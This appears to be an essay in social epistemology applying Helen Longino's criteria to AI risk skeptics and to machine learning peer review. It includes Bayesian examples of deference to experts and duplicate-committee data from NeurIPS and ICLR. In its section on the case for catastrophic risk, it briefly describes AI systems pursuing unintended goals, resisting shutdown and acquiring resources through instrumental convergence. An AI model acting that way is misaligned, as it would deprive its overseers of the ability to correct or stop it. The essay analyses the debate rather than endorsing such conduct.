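# Do AI Risk Skeptics and Mainstream Machine Learning Meet the Standards of Social Objectivity?

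## The four tests of social objectivity and the communities they are applied to

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale, including a permanent loss of human control. Experts are unusually divided about it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea. LeCun is an AI risk skeptic, used here as a neutral term for someone who thinks catastrophic AI risk is negligible, unfounded or not worth attention now.

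Many skeptics have impressive careers, and many sound very sure of themselves. An outsider who cannot follow the technical arguments needs another way to tell whether they have earned their confidence. People can be confident because their claim has survived serious criticism, but also because no serious criticism ever reached them, or because it came from people whom nobody in their field felt obliged to answer. Institutional standing (prestige, posts, prizes, money, and access to media or government) does little to distinguish these cases, since a community can have all of these whether or not criticism reaches its members and gets answered.

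The philosopher of science Helen Longino defines social objectivity as a property of communities, which are more or less objective depending on how well they expose their claims to criticism. Commentators often use tests of this sort to judge the people who warn of catastrophic AI risk, but the tests apply equally well to the people who dismiss it.

### Why objectivity belongs to communities

Eigi (2015) points out in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity* that Longino distinguishes two senses of objectivity. A hypothesis can be objective in the sense that it represents the facts truthfully, or in the sense that people reached it by criteria free of individual bias. Longino's account concerns freedom from bias.

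Longino's argument starts from a gap between evidence and hypotheses. Her *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* explains that data may consist of correlations while hypotheses assert causes, so logic alone cannot take a scientist from the data to the hypothesis. Background assumptions close the gap. Longino's *How Values Can Be Good for Science* gives the example of a hormone that is correlated with a certain behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate the processes in which they occur. A scientist who thought the hormone was a by-product of those processes could accept every measurement and still reject the conclusion.

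Scientists seldom state such assumptions, and people have trouble noticing what they take for granted. Criticism from people who do not share an assumption exposes it, and its holders then have to defend, modify or drop it. An assumption that everyone in a community shares escapes criticism from within, and Longino warns that it may even gain strength because it has persisted in a community whose critical practices otherwise work well. She therefore distinguishes narrow justification, which means surviving scrutiny from every perspective inside a community, from broad justification, which also includes scrutiny from perspectives outside it. A claim about AI that nobody at a machine learning conference disputes may have strong narrow justification but very little broad justification.

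According to Longino, a community need not abandon an assumption when critics show that it lacks firm support, unless the assumption conflicts with agreed data or with the community's other commitments. Members have only to acknowledge that the assumption is contingent "and thus to withdraw excessive confidence". This seems the right standard for AI risk skeptics too, so effective criticism should make them less confident even if it doesn't change their minds.

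### The four criteria

Longino set out four criteria for effective criticism in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and restated them, with one change, in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002).

A community needs recognised public venues where people can criticise evidence, methods and assumptions, and where others value that criticism. Lee and Schunn (2011) note in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* that journals and conferences are the usual examples.

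A community also needs uptake, which for Longino means that its beliefs change over time in response to the criticism its members hear. Tolerating dissenters is not enough. In a single exchange, a response shows uptake if it states the criticism correctly and then answers it, revises the claim, or names the evidence that would decide the matter. A reply that attacks a weaker argument than the one the critic made does not count.

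Public standards are shared criteria that a critic can invoke and that the people being criticized accept as binding. They oblige a community's members to attend to relevant criticism, and they also limit what members have to attend to. A community that professes a standard gives others a way to evaluate its work, and Longino adds that anyone may do so, including outsiders who do not share all of the community's standards. The standards themselves are also open to criticism.

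Longino changed the remaining criterion, which she first called equality of intellectual authority. It required consensus to come from a dialogue in which all relevant perspectives took part, and not from political or economic power or the exclusion of dissenters. Even then, she denied that everyone should have equal authority on every matter regardless of training or past record. By 2002 she had added this qualification to the name, calling the criterion tempered equality of intellectual authority. It requires a community to judge qualified critics by their arguments and not by their rank, funding or group. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), she calls it perhaps the most controversial of the four, and adds that participants can lose equal standing if they do not engage with or respond to criticism. This matters in the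 present case because a prizewinner who ignores objections loses standing in the same way as a crank.

Longino allows that philosophers may eventually settle on conditions other than these four, though she thinks something like them must supplement the ordinary rules of scientific method. In *Amending and Defending Critical Contextual Empiricism*, Borgerson (2009) draws on medical research to propose several modifications.

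### Objections to the account

In 2009 the philosopher Justin Biddle argued that Longino's account is less social than it appears. He took uptake to require that most members of a community be individually open to criticism from any source, an ideal he traced to John Stuart Mill. But people that open could examine their own beliefs evenhandedly in private, so they might find a community useful but would not strictly need one.

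Eigi replies that even perfectly open-minded people would need a community. Standards of good practice change, so a medical researcher who trained before randomised trials became the norm, and who then worked in isolation, would go on applying an outdated standard. People working alone also cannot tell whether they are applying a standard correctly or only think they are. Eigi also thinks that Biddle misreads Longino, who describes researchers as never fully open-minded and treats uptake as something the community does, so if the person who made a claim will not revise it, someone else may.

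On Eigi's reading, a famous skeptical researcher who never concedes a point does not show that a whole community has failed. Like Mill, Eigi argues that stubborn advocates can be useful, because they test the dominant view harder than its own adherents would. The community fails when nobody else in it responds to the objection either. Eigi grants that a community can be responsive only if some of its members are, so a field cannot excuse all of its prominent members by saying that responding to criticism is someone else's job.

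A different objection concerns diversity. Longino holds that excluding women and racial minorities from science is a failure of knowledge as well as an injustice. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, doubts the claim about knowledge. She argues that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement among a diverse group by its own standards, which does not show that a theory fits the world. Longino expects contact with the world to expose bad standards, but Freedman finds that she assumes this without arguing for it. Freedman concludes that the real case for diversity is political, because diversity makes science answer to a wider range of human needs. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, similarly argues that Longino's epistemology ultimately relies on a form of political liberalism.

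Freedman nevertheless concedes the point an outsider needs, that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to include someone who will recognise an unwarranted assumption. If hidden assumptions survive more easily in a community that hears only a few kinds of critic, its members should be less sure of their conclusions. This holds whatever the political value of diversity, and even if agreement among diverse people does not amount to truth.

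Good process does not guarantee truth, as Longino acknowledges. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, her criteria concern process objectivity (whether methods are free of individual bias), not product objectivity (whether theories represent the world accurately). Longino's own entry in the encyclopedia, on the social dimensions of science, gives an example from medicine. Doctors long attributed peptic ulcers to acid, until a new staining method revealed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used network models to suggest that researchers gave up the bacterial hypothesis too early because they communicated too closely. When everyone hears everyone else's results, a whole community can settle on the wrong answer before the right one gathers support. Other modellers found that the effect disappears under different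 settings, so the models illustrate a possible risk but do not prove that it occurs in any given field.

A community could also do badly on all four criteria and still be right about AI, by luck or sound instinct. A poor result is therefore little direct evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, but it does affect how much weight an outsider can put on the skeptics' confidence. The philosopher Miriam Solomon has proposed an alternative account that judges communities by the empirical successes of the theories they accept and by how biases are spread among their members. This account is difficult to apply to a catastrophe that has not occurred and that, in its worst form, would leave nobody to assess the results. Outsiders can check forecasts about intermediate steps in the meantime, but most of what else they can inspect is how a community handles criticism.

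Public standards raise two further difficulties. If a community's own goals determine which criticism is relevant, the community can dismiss criticism by defining its goals narrowly. Lari (2024), in *What counts as relevant criticism?*, examines this tension through the case of mainstream economics and its feminist critics. Machine learning researchers whose declared aim is better performance on standard tests could likewise call any argument about human extinction irrelevant to their work, and for most conference papers they would be right. But researchers who state publicly that extinction is not a serious concern can no longer use this defense, because they have made a claim about extinction that is itself open to criticism.

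People can also apply a good standard in a biased way without noticing. Lee and Schunn describe a classic 1982 experiment in which psychologists resubmitted articles to the prestigious psychology journals that had already published them, using invented names from low-prestige institutions. The journals rejected nearly 90 per cent of them, compared with a normal rate of 80 per cent, and often cited "serious methodological flaws". Because the normal rate is so high, some of the rejections may reflect the unpredictability of reviewing rather than snobbery. Either way, the reviewers' stated reasons did not reveal what had driven their decisions. Showing that a field has public standards is therefore weaker evidence of objectivity than showing that it applies them evenly.

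### Three communities and what they deny

The usual argument for catastrophic AI risk is that people will build systems that surpass humans at most tasks, that some of those systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and that such systems will be hard to stop. The last step rests partly on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to share some subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. For example, a system that manages a factory and a system that proves theorems would each achieve more if it kept running and had more computing power. The claim does not require that the systems fear death or feel greed, only that these subgoals are useful for reaching their final goals.

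A skeptic may deny that the capability will come, at least for a long time, deny that it would be dangerous, or deny that the matter deserves attention now. These denials call for different evidence. The first is a forecast, which events can refute. The second is a claim about how capable systems would behave, and it often depends on an assumption of the kind that Longino describes. For instance, the argument that machines would not resist being switched off because they have no urge to survive works only if resistance requires an urge. Instrumental convergence directly challenges that assumption. The assumption may be correct, but a skeptic who relies on it has to state and defend it. The third denial is a judgement about priorities. A person can hold it while granting that the danger is real, if they think that the danger is remote or that early work would not help.

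Skeptics come mainly from three communities, and each has its characteristic denial.

Conference researchers belong to mainstream machine learning, the community organised around conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Skeptics among them most often deny the capability, arguing that present methods lack something essential or that the dangerous systems are too far off to study usefully. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

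Industry and investor commentators are executives, founders and venture capitalists who write essays, give interviews and lobby governments. They seldom deny AI's capabilities, since their businesses depend on them, but they typically deny its dangers. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that AI is not alive and has no motives of its own.

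Academic critics include linguists, sociologists, ethicists and some computer scientists. They typically deny that the matter deserves attention now. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of the best known, have argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI companies already cause, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. Many academic critics also doubt the capability.

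Some people belong to two of these communities, and some move from one denial to another as the technology changes. There is nothing wrong with such a move if they acknowledge that the earlier claim failed. Otherwise, they can remain just as confident while replacing their reasons one after another.

Mainstream machine learning here means the research community as a whole, whatever its members think of AI risk. It is not a community of skeptics. Hinton and Bengio, who built much of the field, warn about AI risk, and surveys find that many conference authors assign a real probability to extremely bad outcomes. The community's venues and habits of criticism can be examined separately from the opinions of its skeptics.

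### One question for each criterion

Longino's criteria are ideals that communities meet to different degrees. Applying them to the dismissal of catastrophic AI risk requires questions that are answerable from the public record. The same questions apply to people who warn of the risk and to scholars who study the skeptics.

| Criterion | Observable question | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Venues | Can a critic publish an objection to the dismissal in a place that the skeptic's own community reads and values? | Journals, conference tracks and published replies, and whether anyone has used them for this purpose |
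| Uptake | When a critic raises a specific objection, does anyone in the community state it correctly and then answer it, revise the claim or name the evidence that would decide? | Debates and exchanges in which both sides are on record, and later statements by the same people |
| Public standards | Which criterion has the skeptic accepted in advance by which others could show the dismissal to be wrong? | Dated forecasts, definitions of the missing capability, admitted errors |
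| Tempered equality of intellectual authority | Does a qualified critic's argument get the same hearing when the critic lacks rank, money or the right affiliation? | Whose objections receive replies, and whether the replies address the argument or the person |

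## When a community's dismissal deserves deference

Nobody can check every expert claim personally, and most people do well to trust engineers about bridges and doctors about antibiotics. AI risk skeptics can appeal to the same habit. Machine learning researchers know more about AI than almost anyone else, so if they dismiss catastrophic AI risk, outsiders seem to have good reason to dismiss it too. This argument from standing has three premises and a conclusion:

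1. Machine learning has working criticism on its own questions.
2. That criticism has reached the question of catastrophic risk.
3. The community on the whole denies the risk.
4. Outsiders should therefore defer to the denial.

### What would defeat the argument

Machine learning researchers share code, compete on common tests and review one another's papers, so a bad idea about how to train a network often fails in public. Evidence that reviewers decide almost at random, or that known errors go uncorrected, would be a reason to doubt that this criticism works. A field's prestige doesn't guarantee that it does. After the 2008 financial crisis, many economists blamed their models for the state of macroeconomics, but Lari, in *The problems of macroeconomics as institutional problems*, traces the trouble further, to weaknesses in the institutions that Longino thinks effective criticism needs.

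Even if criticism works well inside machine learning, the skeptics' reasons for dismissing catastrophic risk may never have faced it. One sign of this is that critics have made their case in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, which is why *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws the arguments it analyses from popular media. It also matters whether researchers know the arguments they reject, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to find out.

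A field may also lack some of the expertise that a question requires. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) argues that people are experts only on questions for which they have enough evidence and enough skill to interpret it. It calls a question hybridized when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining what killed the dinosaurs involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe also looks like a hybridized question. Machine learning researchers know how developers train systems, but the answer also depends on how companies and governments will use them, how well people can secure them, and how fast the technology will advance. A contributor to the forum discussion *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus* concludes that technical AI researchers may be the best experts available on AI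 risk but are still not good ones, because their job is to make local progress rather than forecast where the whole field is going.

The claim that the community denies the risk is the easiest to test, and it is doubtful, given the warnings from Hinton and Bengio and the survey answers of many conference authors. Even if a large majority of the community were skeptical, that would not amount to a scientific consensus. Hawks's *Consilience, convergence, and consensus* reports an editorial in which Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, complains that the public mistakes consensus for the result of an opinion poll, when scientists mean a process of weighing evidence.

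Deference could be a mistake even if all three premises were true, because a whole field can share a bias, and outsiders cannot correct for it by consulting more people who share it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias can also have motives other than money. A reader commenting on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* suggests that AI researchers who accept the risk may have to think of themselves as doing harm, which gives them a motive to reject the arguments. This is speculation and does not show that any particular researcher is biased.

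### An example of expertise that did not carry over

The dispute over how COVID-19 spreads shows that a field can handle its own questions competently and still fail on a neighbouring one. Infection-control specialists knew a great deal about preventing infections in hospitals. They held that respiratory diseases spread mainly through large droplets, which fall to the ground within a metre or two, and the measures they recommended, such as keeping a distance, worked reasonably well. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization declared that the virus was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called contrary claims misinformation.

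However, whether exhaled particles float or fall is a question of physics. In *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) found that official guidance put the boundary between floating and falling particles at 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The correct boundary is about 100 microns, as a researcher had published in 1934, and a particle of that size has more than a thousand times the mass of a 5-micron one. Health authorities also treated easy infection at close range as proof that falling droplets were responsible. But floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so either kind of particle could explain the pattern.

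Aerosol scientists could have corrected these mistakes. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, describe how health authorities kept these scientists, mostly chemists and engineers, out of the main decision-making committees, while the dominant specialists regarded their methods as weak. The WHO commissioned a review of airborne transmission without input from aerosol science. As Jimenez and colleagues recount, the review considered only whether researchers had found viable virus in the air. Nobody had managed the equivalent for tuberculosis, measles or chickenpox, which are all accepted as airborne diseases. Until December 2021, the WHO did not state clearly on its website that airborne transmission mattered.

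Both papers come from parties to the dispute, including Greenhalgh, who co-wrote each of them. She and her colleagues acknowledge that some scientists still rejected their view in 2021. Their explanation of why the authorities resisted therefore deserves some caution, but the 5-micron error is a matter of measurement and does not depend on anyone's motives.

The example shows that a field's good ordinary work doesn't establish that its verdict on a nearby question is sound. Anyone defending the argument from standing also needs to check whether that verdict was exposed to the right criticism. The example doesn't show that machine learning researchers have made a similar mistake.

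### How much a dismissal should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk from AI is serious and a 90 per cent chance that it is small, and an expert then dismisses it. By Bayes' rule, how far the dismissal should lower the outsider's estimate of a serious risk depends on how much likelier the expert was to dismiss the risk if it is small than if it is serious.

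Experts who have not examined the arguments will tend to dismiss the risk either way. Their general experience of AI might make them slightly better than chance, so suppose they dismiss it with probability 0.7 if it is small and 0.6 if it is serious. The outsider's new probability that the risk is serious is

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.69 ≈ 8.7 per cent.

Experts who have examined the arguments should be better at telling the two situations apart. If they dismiss the risk with probability 0.8 when it is small and 0.2 when it is serious, the result is

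(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.74 ≈ 2.7 per cent.

Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the results only illustrate the reasoning. But they show that the same words from equally eminent people can be very weak evidence or quite strong evidence, depending on what those people did before forming their view. How common dismissal is makes no difference. If the unexamined dismissals had probabilities of 0.98 and 0.84, almost everyone in the field would dismiss the risk, but the ratio would be the same and the outsider would still end up at 8.7 per cent.

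Even a 2.7 per cent chance of human extinction would be large, so deferring to informed skeptics on the probability would not settle whether the risk deserves attention.

An outsider who cannot follow the technical arguments may still be able to tell which pair of numbers is closer to the truth. Goldman suggests watching how experts argue. If one expert always rebuts the other's evidence and the other never does the same, the first probably knows more about the question. Goldman distinguishes this from debating skill, warning that a quick and polished speaker can seem better informed than they are.

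#### Why many dismissals may count as one

Ten unexamined dismissals, though each is weak evidence, would together reduce the outsider's estimate from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent if the experts had reached their views independently. But researchers read the same essays, follow the same prominent people and repeat the same comparisons, so their views are not fully independent.

Goldman works out what this does to the evidence. The combined weight of two dismissals is the product of two ratios:

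- how much likelier the first expert is to dismiss the risk if it is small than if it is serious, and
- how much likelier the second is to agree with the first if the risk is small than if it is serious.

If the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong, the second ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Even someone who agrees with the first expert only 40 per cent of the time is a non-discriminating reflector if that rate is the same in both cases. If a thousand researchers reflect one famous skeptic in this way, their agreement gives an outsider no more reason to accept the skeptic's view than the skeptic's word alone.

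Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Suppose an informed skeptic has already lowered the outsider's probability that the risk is serious to 2.7 per cent, and a colleague then agrees with the skeptic. If the colleague had a 0.9 probability of agreeing if the risk is small and 0.85 if it is serious, the outsider's probability falls only to about 2.6 per cent. To lower it much further, the colleague would have to investigate separately, or check the skeptic's reasons for flaws and find that the reasons hold up.

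*When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for caution is that people may choose carefully whom to follow. If capable researchers tend to follow a skeptic only after noticing that she is usually right, their support is evidence of her reliability. But this is consistent with Goldman's calculation, because such followers would be less likely to agree with someone who was wrong. The outsider still needs a reason to think that the followers chose her with this question in mind, and not because she had won prizes for other work.

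### The case for dismissing without engaging

Skeptics can reply that this is too much to expect of them. Prominent scientists receive far more theories than they could read, many from cranks who may be happy to argue indefinitely. If scientists had to study every claim of catastrophe, anyone could use up a field's time by inventing one. Scientists therefore need quick ways to reject most ideas unread, and these can be reasonable even though they sometimes reject a good idea.

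In 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger, in *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, described eight such rules of thumb ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Viewed quickly, the case for AI takeover looks bad because:

- outsiders make it, not experts
- alarm about new technologies has usually been wrong
- nobody offers a concrete account of how the disaster would happen
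- the idea comes from science fiction
- nobody can test it
- it is too extreme
- it does not fit researchers' own experience of AI systems, which seem stupid
- it is too far off to plan for.

Krueger takes the risk seriously and thinks that several of these reactions rest on misunderstandings. But he grants that the heuristics are often accurate elsewhere, and that even considering an idea takes effort. He thinks researchers should be willing to consider a well-made case from someone they respect or know personally, but he is ambivalent about whether those who have only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk have to look into it.

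Some of the heuristics are persuasive. A commenter on *A list of good heuristics*, reviewing it for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, wrote that six of the eight made them distinctly more skeptical even after learning the arguments. The other two, that only outsiders worry and that the idea comes from science fiction, are factually wrong. Another commenter noted that the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that an "intelligence explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it. The appeal to personal experience is also weaker now, because few researchers would still call their best systems stupid.

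A commenter on Krueger's post separates two ideas in the complaint that nobody can test the claim. The first is that research goes better when experiments quickly expose mistakes. This is true, and it had kept the commenter away from AI safety for years. The second is that people should believe only what someone has already verified. That rule fails when a claim is about the future or when testing it would be disastrous, because people then have to decide what to do before they have the result.

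A heuristic that requires no knowledge of machine learning also deserves no extra deference when a machine learning researcher uses it. Outsiders already know that predictions of doom have usually failed, and may have started by putting the risk at 10 per cent instead of 50 for that reason. If they lower their estimate again because a researcher dismisses the risk on the same grounds, they count the same evidence twice.

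#### Who bears the burden of proof

Skeptics often add that people who make a startling claim have to prove it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Marc Andreessen's argument and lists among his explicit premises that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The argument also needs a premise he leaves implicit, that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim. Longino wants critics to bring this kind of background assumption into the open. Extinction would be an extraordinary event, but a claim is extraordinary in the relevant sense when it conflicts with what people already know. It is less obvious that this claim does, since nobody has any experience of machines that surpass humans at most tasks.

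A burden of proof also sets what to assume until the evidence is in, and institutions set it differently. *Affirmative safety* (2024) notes that in high-risk industries with mature risk management, developers have to show that their activities keep risks below an acceptable level. Infection control had the opposite rule. According to Jimenez and colleagues, specialists assumed that a respiratory disease spread by droplets unless there was extremely conclusive proof otherwise, and this rule caused much of the delay.

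Whichever rule is best for AI, it cannot justify confidently denying the risk. Skeptics may remain unpersuaded if the people who warn of catastrophe fail to prove their case, but the claim that the risk is negligible needs its own evidence.

### When a community may ignore a critic

Lari distinguishes two levels of discussion so that communities cannot escape criticism by defining their goals narrowly. In ordinary scientific discussion, people ask whether methods and assumptions serve a community's goals, and critics must accept those goals as given. In discussion about science, people ask whether the goals are worth pursuing. At that level, a community cannot reply that a criticism does not serve its goals, because that would assume what the critic disputes.

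Lari thinks criticism of a community's goals is relevant if it appeals to something widely accepted as a proper aim of science, such as benefiting humanity. Preventing human extinction surely qualifies, so the field cannot ignore someone who asks whether it should be trying to build ever more capable systems.

A community must respond to relevant criticism, but it doesn't have to agree with it. Lari also keeps two limits on this duty. Critics should not keep repeating a point after an adequate response, and the work of responding should not fall unfairly on a few researchers. But stating disagreement does not count as a response. Lari found that mainstream economists had often described their discipline in ways that conflicted with the feminist critics' view, without arguing against it. One of these critics had published in a leading economics journal, yet Lari could find hardly any references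 to her paper in mainstream journals.

A community may also argue that others are better placed to study a question. Economists might say that qualitative research belongs in sociology, and machine learning researchers might leave catastrophic risk to specialists in AI safety. This division of labour is legitimate, but a community that leaves a question to others should not also claim to know the answer.

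### Three cases

Physicists can dismiss a new design for a perpetual-motion machine without studying it, and their dismissal is still well informed. The laws of thermodynamics rule out every such machine, so physicists have already answered the inventor's point. They have also accepted a public standard, because a working machine would prove them wrong and the inventor is free to build one. Skeptics who think that warnings about AI deserve the same treatment would have to name an established principle that rules out the danger, and saying that the warnings sound like science fiction does not name one.

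In 1854 John Snow, a doctor outside the public health establishment, correctly argued that contaminated water was spreading cholera in London. His work on anaesthesia had taught him how gases behave, and he saw that cholera did not spread like a gas. The Board of Health, which blamed foul air, saw "no reason to adopt this belief", and Snow died before his discovery won acceptance in 1866. Jimenez and colleagues compare his reception with that of Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in Vienna in 1847 that handwashing greatly reduced deaths from childbed fever. Doctors did not accept this until more than 20 years after Semmelweis died.

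The defence is weaker here. Snow and Semmelweis would have failed several of Krueger's heuristics, and Krueger's exception for people whom researchers respect or know personally would not help an outsider without connections. The exception also fits badly with tempered equality of intellectual authority, which requires a hearing based on the argument. Still, people remember the outsiders who were right and forget most of the cranks, so these cases do not show how often quick dismissal goes wrong. It would be unreasonable to expect every busy doctor to have investigated Semmelweis's claims, but somebody in the community needed to check his figures, and everyone else needed to say that they hadn't looked into the matter instead of saying that he was wrong.

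*A warning endorsed by leaders of the field.* In 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The field has little excuse for not engaging with this warning, because the signatories are clearly not cranks or outsiders and thousands of researchers can share the work of replying. In the example above, an informed expert who declines to dismiss the risk would raise the outsider's probability from 10 to about 31 per cent, and an equally informed skeptic would then bring it back to 10. An outsider who heard only the skeptic would drop to 2.7 per cent, so the argument from standing can badly mislead people who count the eminent experts on only one side.

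The signatories' standing does not make them right. The chief executives have commercial interests in how people see AI, signatures on a shared statement are not independent, and distinguished scientists can be badly wrong outside their fields. Ballantyne's main example is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. The medical establishment dismissed him as a crackpot, but only after researchers had tested the treatment and found that it did not have the effects he claimed.

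## How reliably conference peer review judges machine learning papers

The argument from standing assumes that machine learning has working criticism on its own questions. Much of this criticism happens in peer review at conferences, the field's main publication venues. Acceptance also brings standing, because employers and funders tend to treat it as a sign of good work. If reviewers accepted papers almost at random, neither the papers nor the reputations built on them would deserve much trust.

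### How a conference decides

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), the programme chairs of NeurIPS 2021, describe its review procedure in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Authors submitted 9,122 papers without their names on them, to guard against prestige bias. Nearly every paper received at least three reviews from a pool of more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Each reviewer wrote an assessment, scored the paper from 1 to 10 and stated how confident they were. Authors then had a week to write a rebuttal, after which the reviewers discussed the paper among themselves and, if necessary, with the authors. An area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a set of papers, weighed all of this and recommended a decision. More senior chairs compared the recommendations and helped to settle borderline cases. The conference accepted 25.6 per cent of submissions.

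Large conferences accept a fairly stable share of papers, usually between a quarter and a third. A paper therefore has to outrank other submissions, and in the crowded middle of the ranking a small difference of opinion can decide whether it is accepted.

### Two experiments with duplicate committees

The most direct test of this procedure is to run it twice on the same papers. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first such test in machine learning as programme chairs of NeurIPS 2014, and *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits it. They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 per cent, compared with the 37.5 per cent expected if they had decided at random. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 papers were on both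 lists, so different reviewers would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. The sample was small, and the true overlap could plausibly lie between about 38 and 64 per cent.

Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The two committees disagreed about 203 of them, or 23.0 per cent, whereas random decisions would have produced disagreement about 35.1 per cent. As in 2014, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since then, but the consistency of decisions had not clearly changed.

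These disagreements are not all equally worrying. The organisers later asked the chairs responsible for the disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45 per cent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee was right. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. These cases matter more for judging a field's criticism, because a committee that overlooks a faulty proof has failed at its main job, while different rankings of borderline papers may only reflect different tastes. It is unclear from the answers how common such failures were.

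The two committees also disagreed about the best papers. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. These honours add to a researcher's reputation, but they depend even more than acceptance does on which reviewers a paper gets.

Some inconsistency is probably unavoidable. When the 2021 organisers asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed about a third of the time. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that half of the variation in reviewers' scores in 2014 came from opinions peculiar to one reviewer, after allowing for some reviewers being harsher than others. They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. Two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

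Cortes and Lawrence tested the reviewers' judgments by counting how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22), which suggests that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected paper gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since people also cite papers because they are fashionable or convenient. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that a high score at NeurIPS identifies the most important work.

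It does count in the field's favour that the people running its leading conference tested their own process and published unflattering results.

### A weaker first reading at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders can estimate what a duplicate-committee experiment would show, though ICLR has not run one. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analyses the ratings reviewers gave before any rebuttal or discussion. The data run from ICLR 2023 to ICLR 2027, whose reviewers posted their first ratings in autumn 2026.

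Their model treats each review as *x* = *s* + *e*, where *s* is the paper's quality and *e* is an error specific to that review. If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of *v*, two reviews of the same paper have a correlation of 1/(1 + *v*). A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always matched, and 0 that they were unrelated. For ICLR 2027, the best fit to the ratings is *v* = 4.21, which gives a correlation of about 0.19, compared with 0.27 in 2023.

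Arbuzov and colleagues then simulated a conference for each year, using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper. The simulated conference accepts the 32 per cent of papers with the highest average ratings, close to the share that ICLR accepted in 2024 and 2025. Running it again with new reviewers shows what share of the accepted papers would be accepted again. If acceptance were random, that share would be 32 per cent.

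| ICLR | Reviewed papers (counted) | Correlation between two readings (modelled) | Accepted list returned by a rerun (modelled) | Papers in the top tenth by quality that are rejected (modelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 56.4% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 54.3% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 53.6% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 52.4% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 47.0% | 25% |

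The number of papers is a count. The correlations are estimated from real ratings and adjusted for the coarseness of the rating scale. Without that adjustment, the correlation falls similarly, from 0.245 in 2023 to 0.156 in 2027. The last two columns depend more on assumptions, because the simulated conference decides on first-round ratings alone and breaks ties at random. The real ICLR decides after rebuttal and discussion, so 47 per cent is not a prediction of what a second real committee would do.

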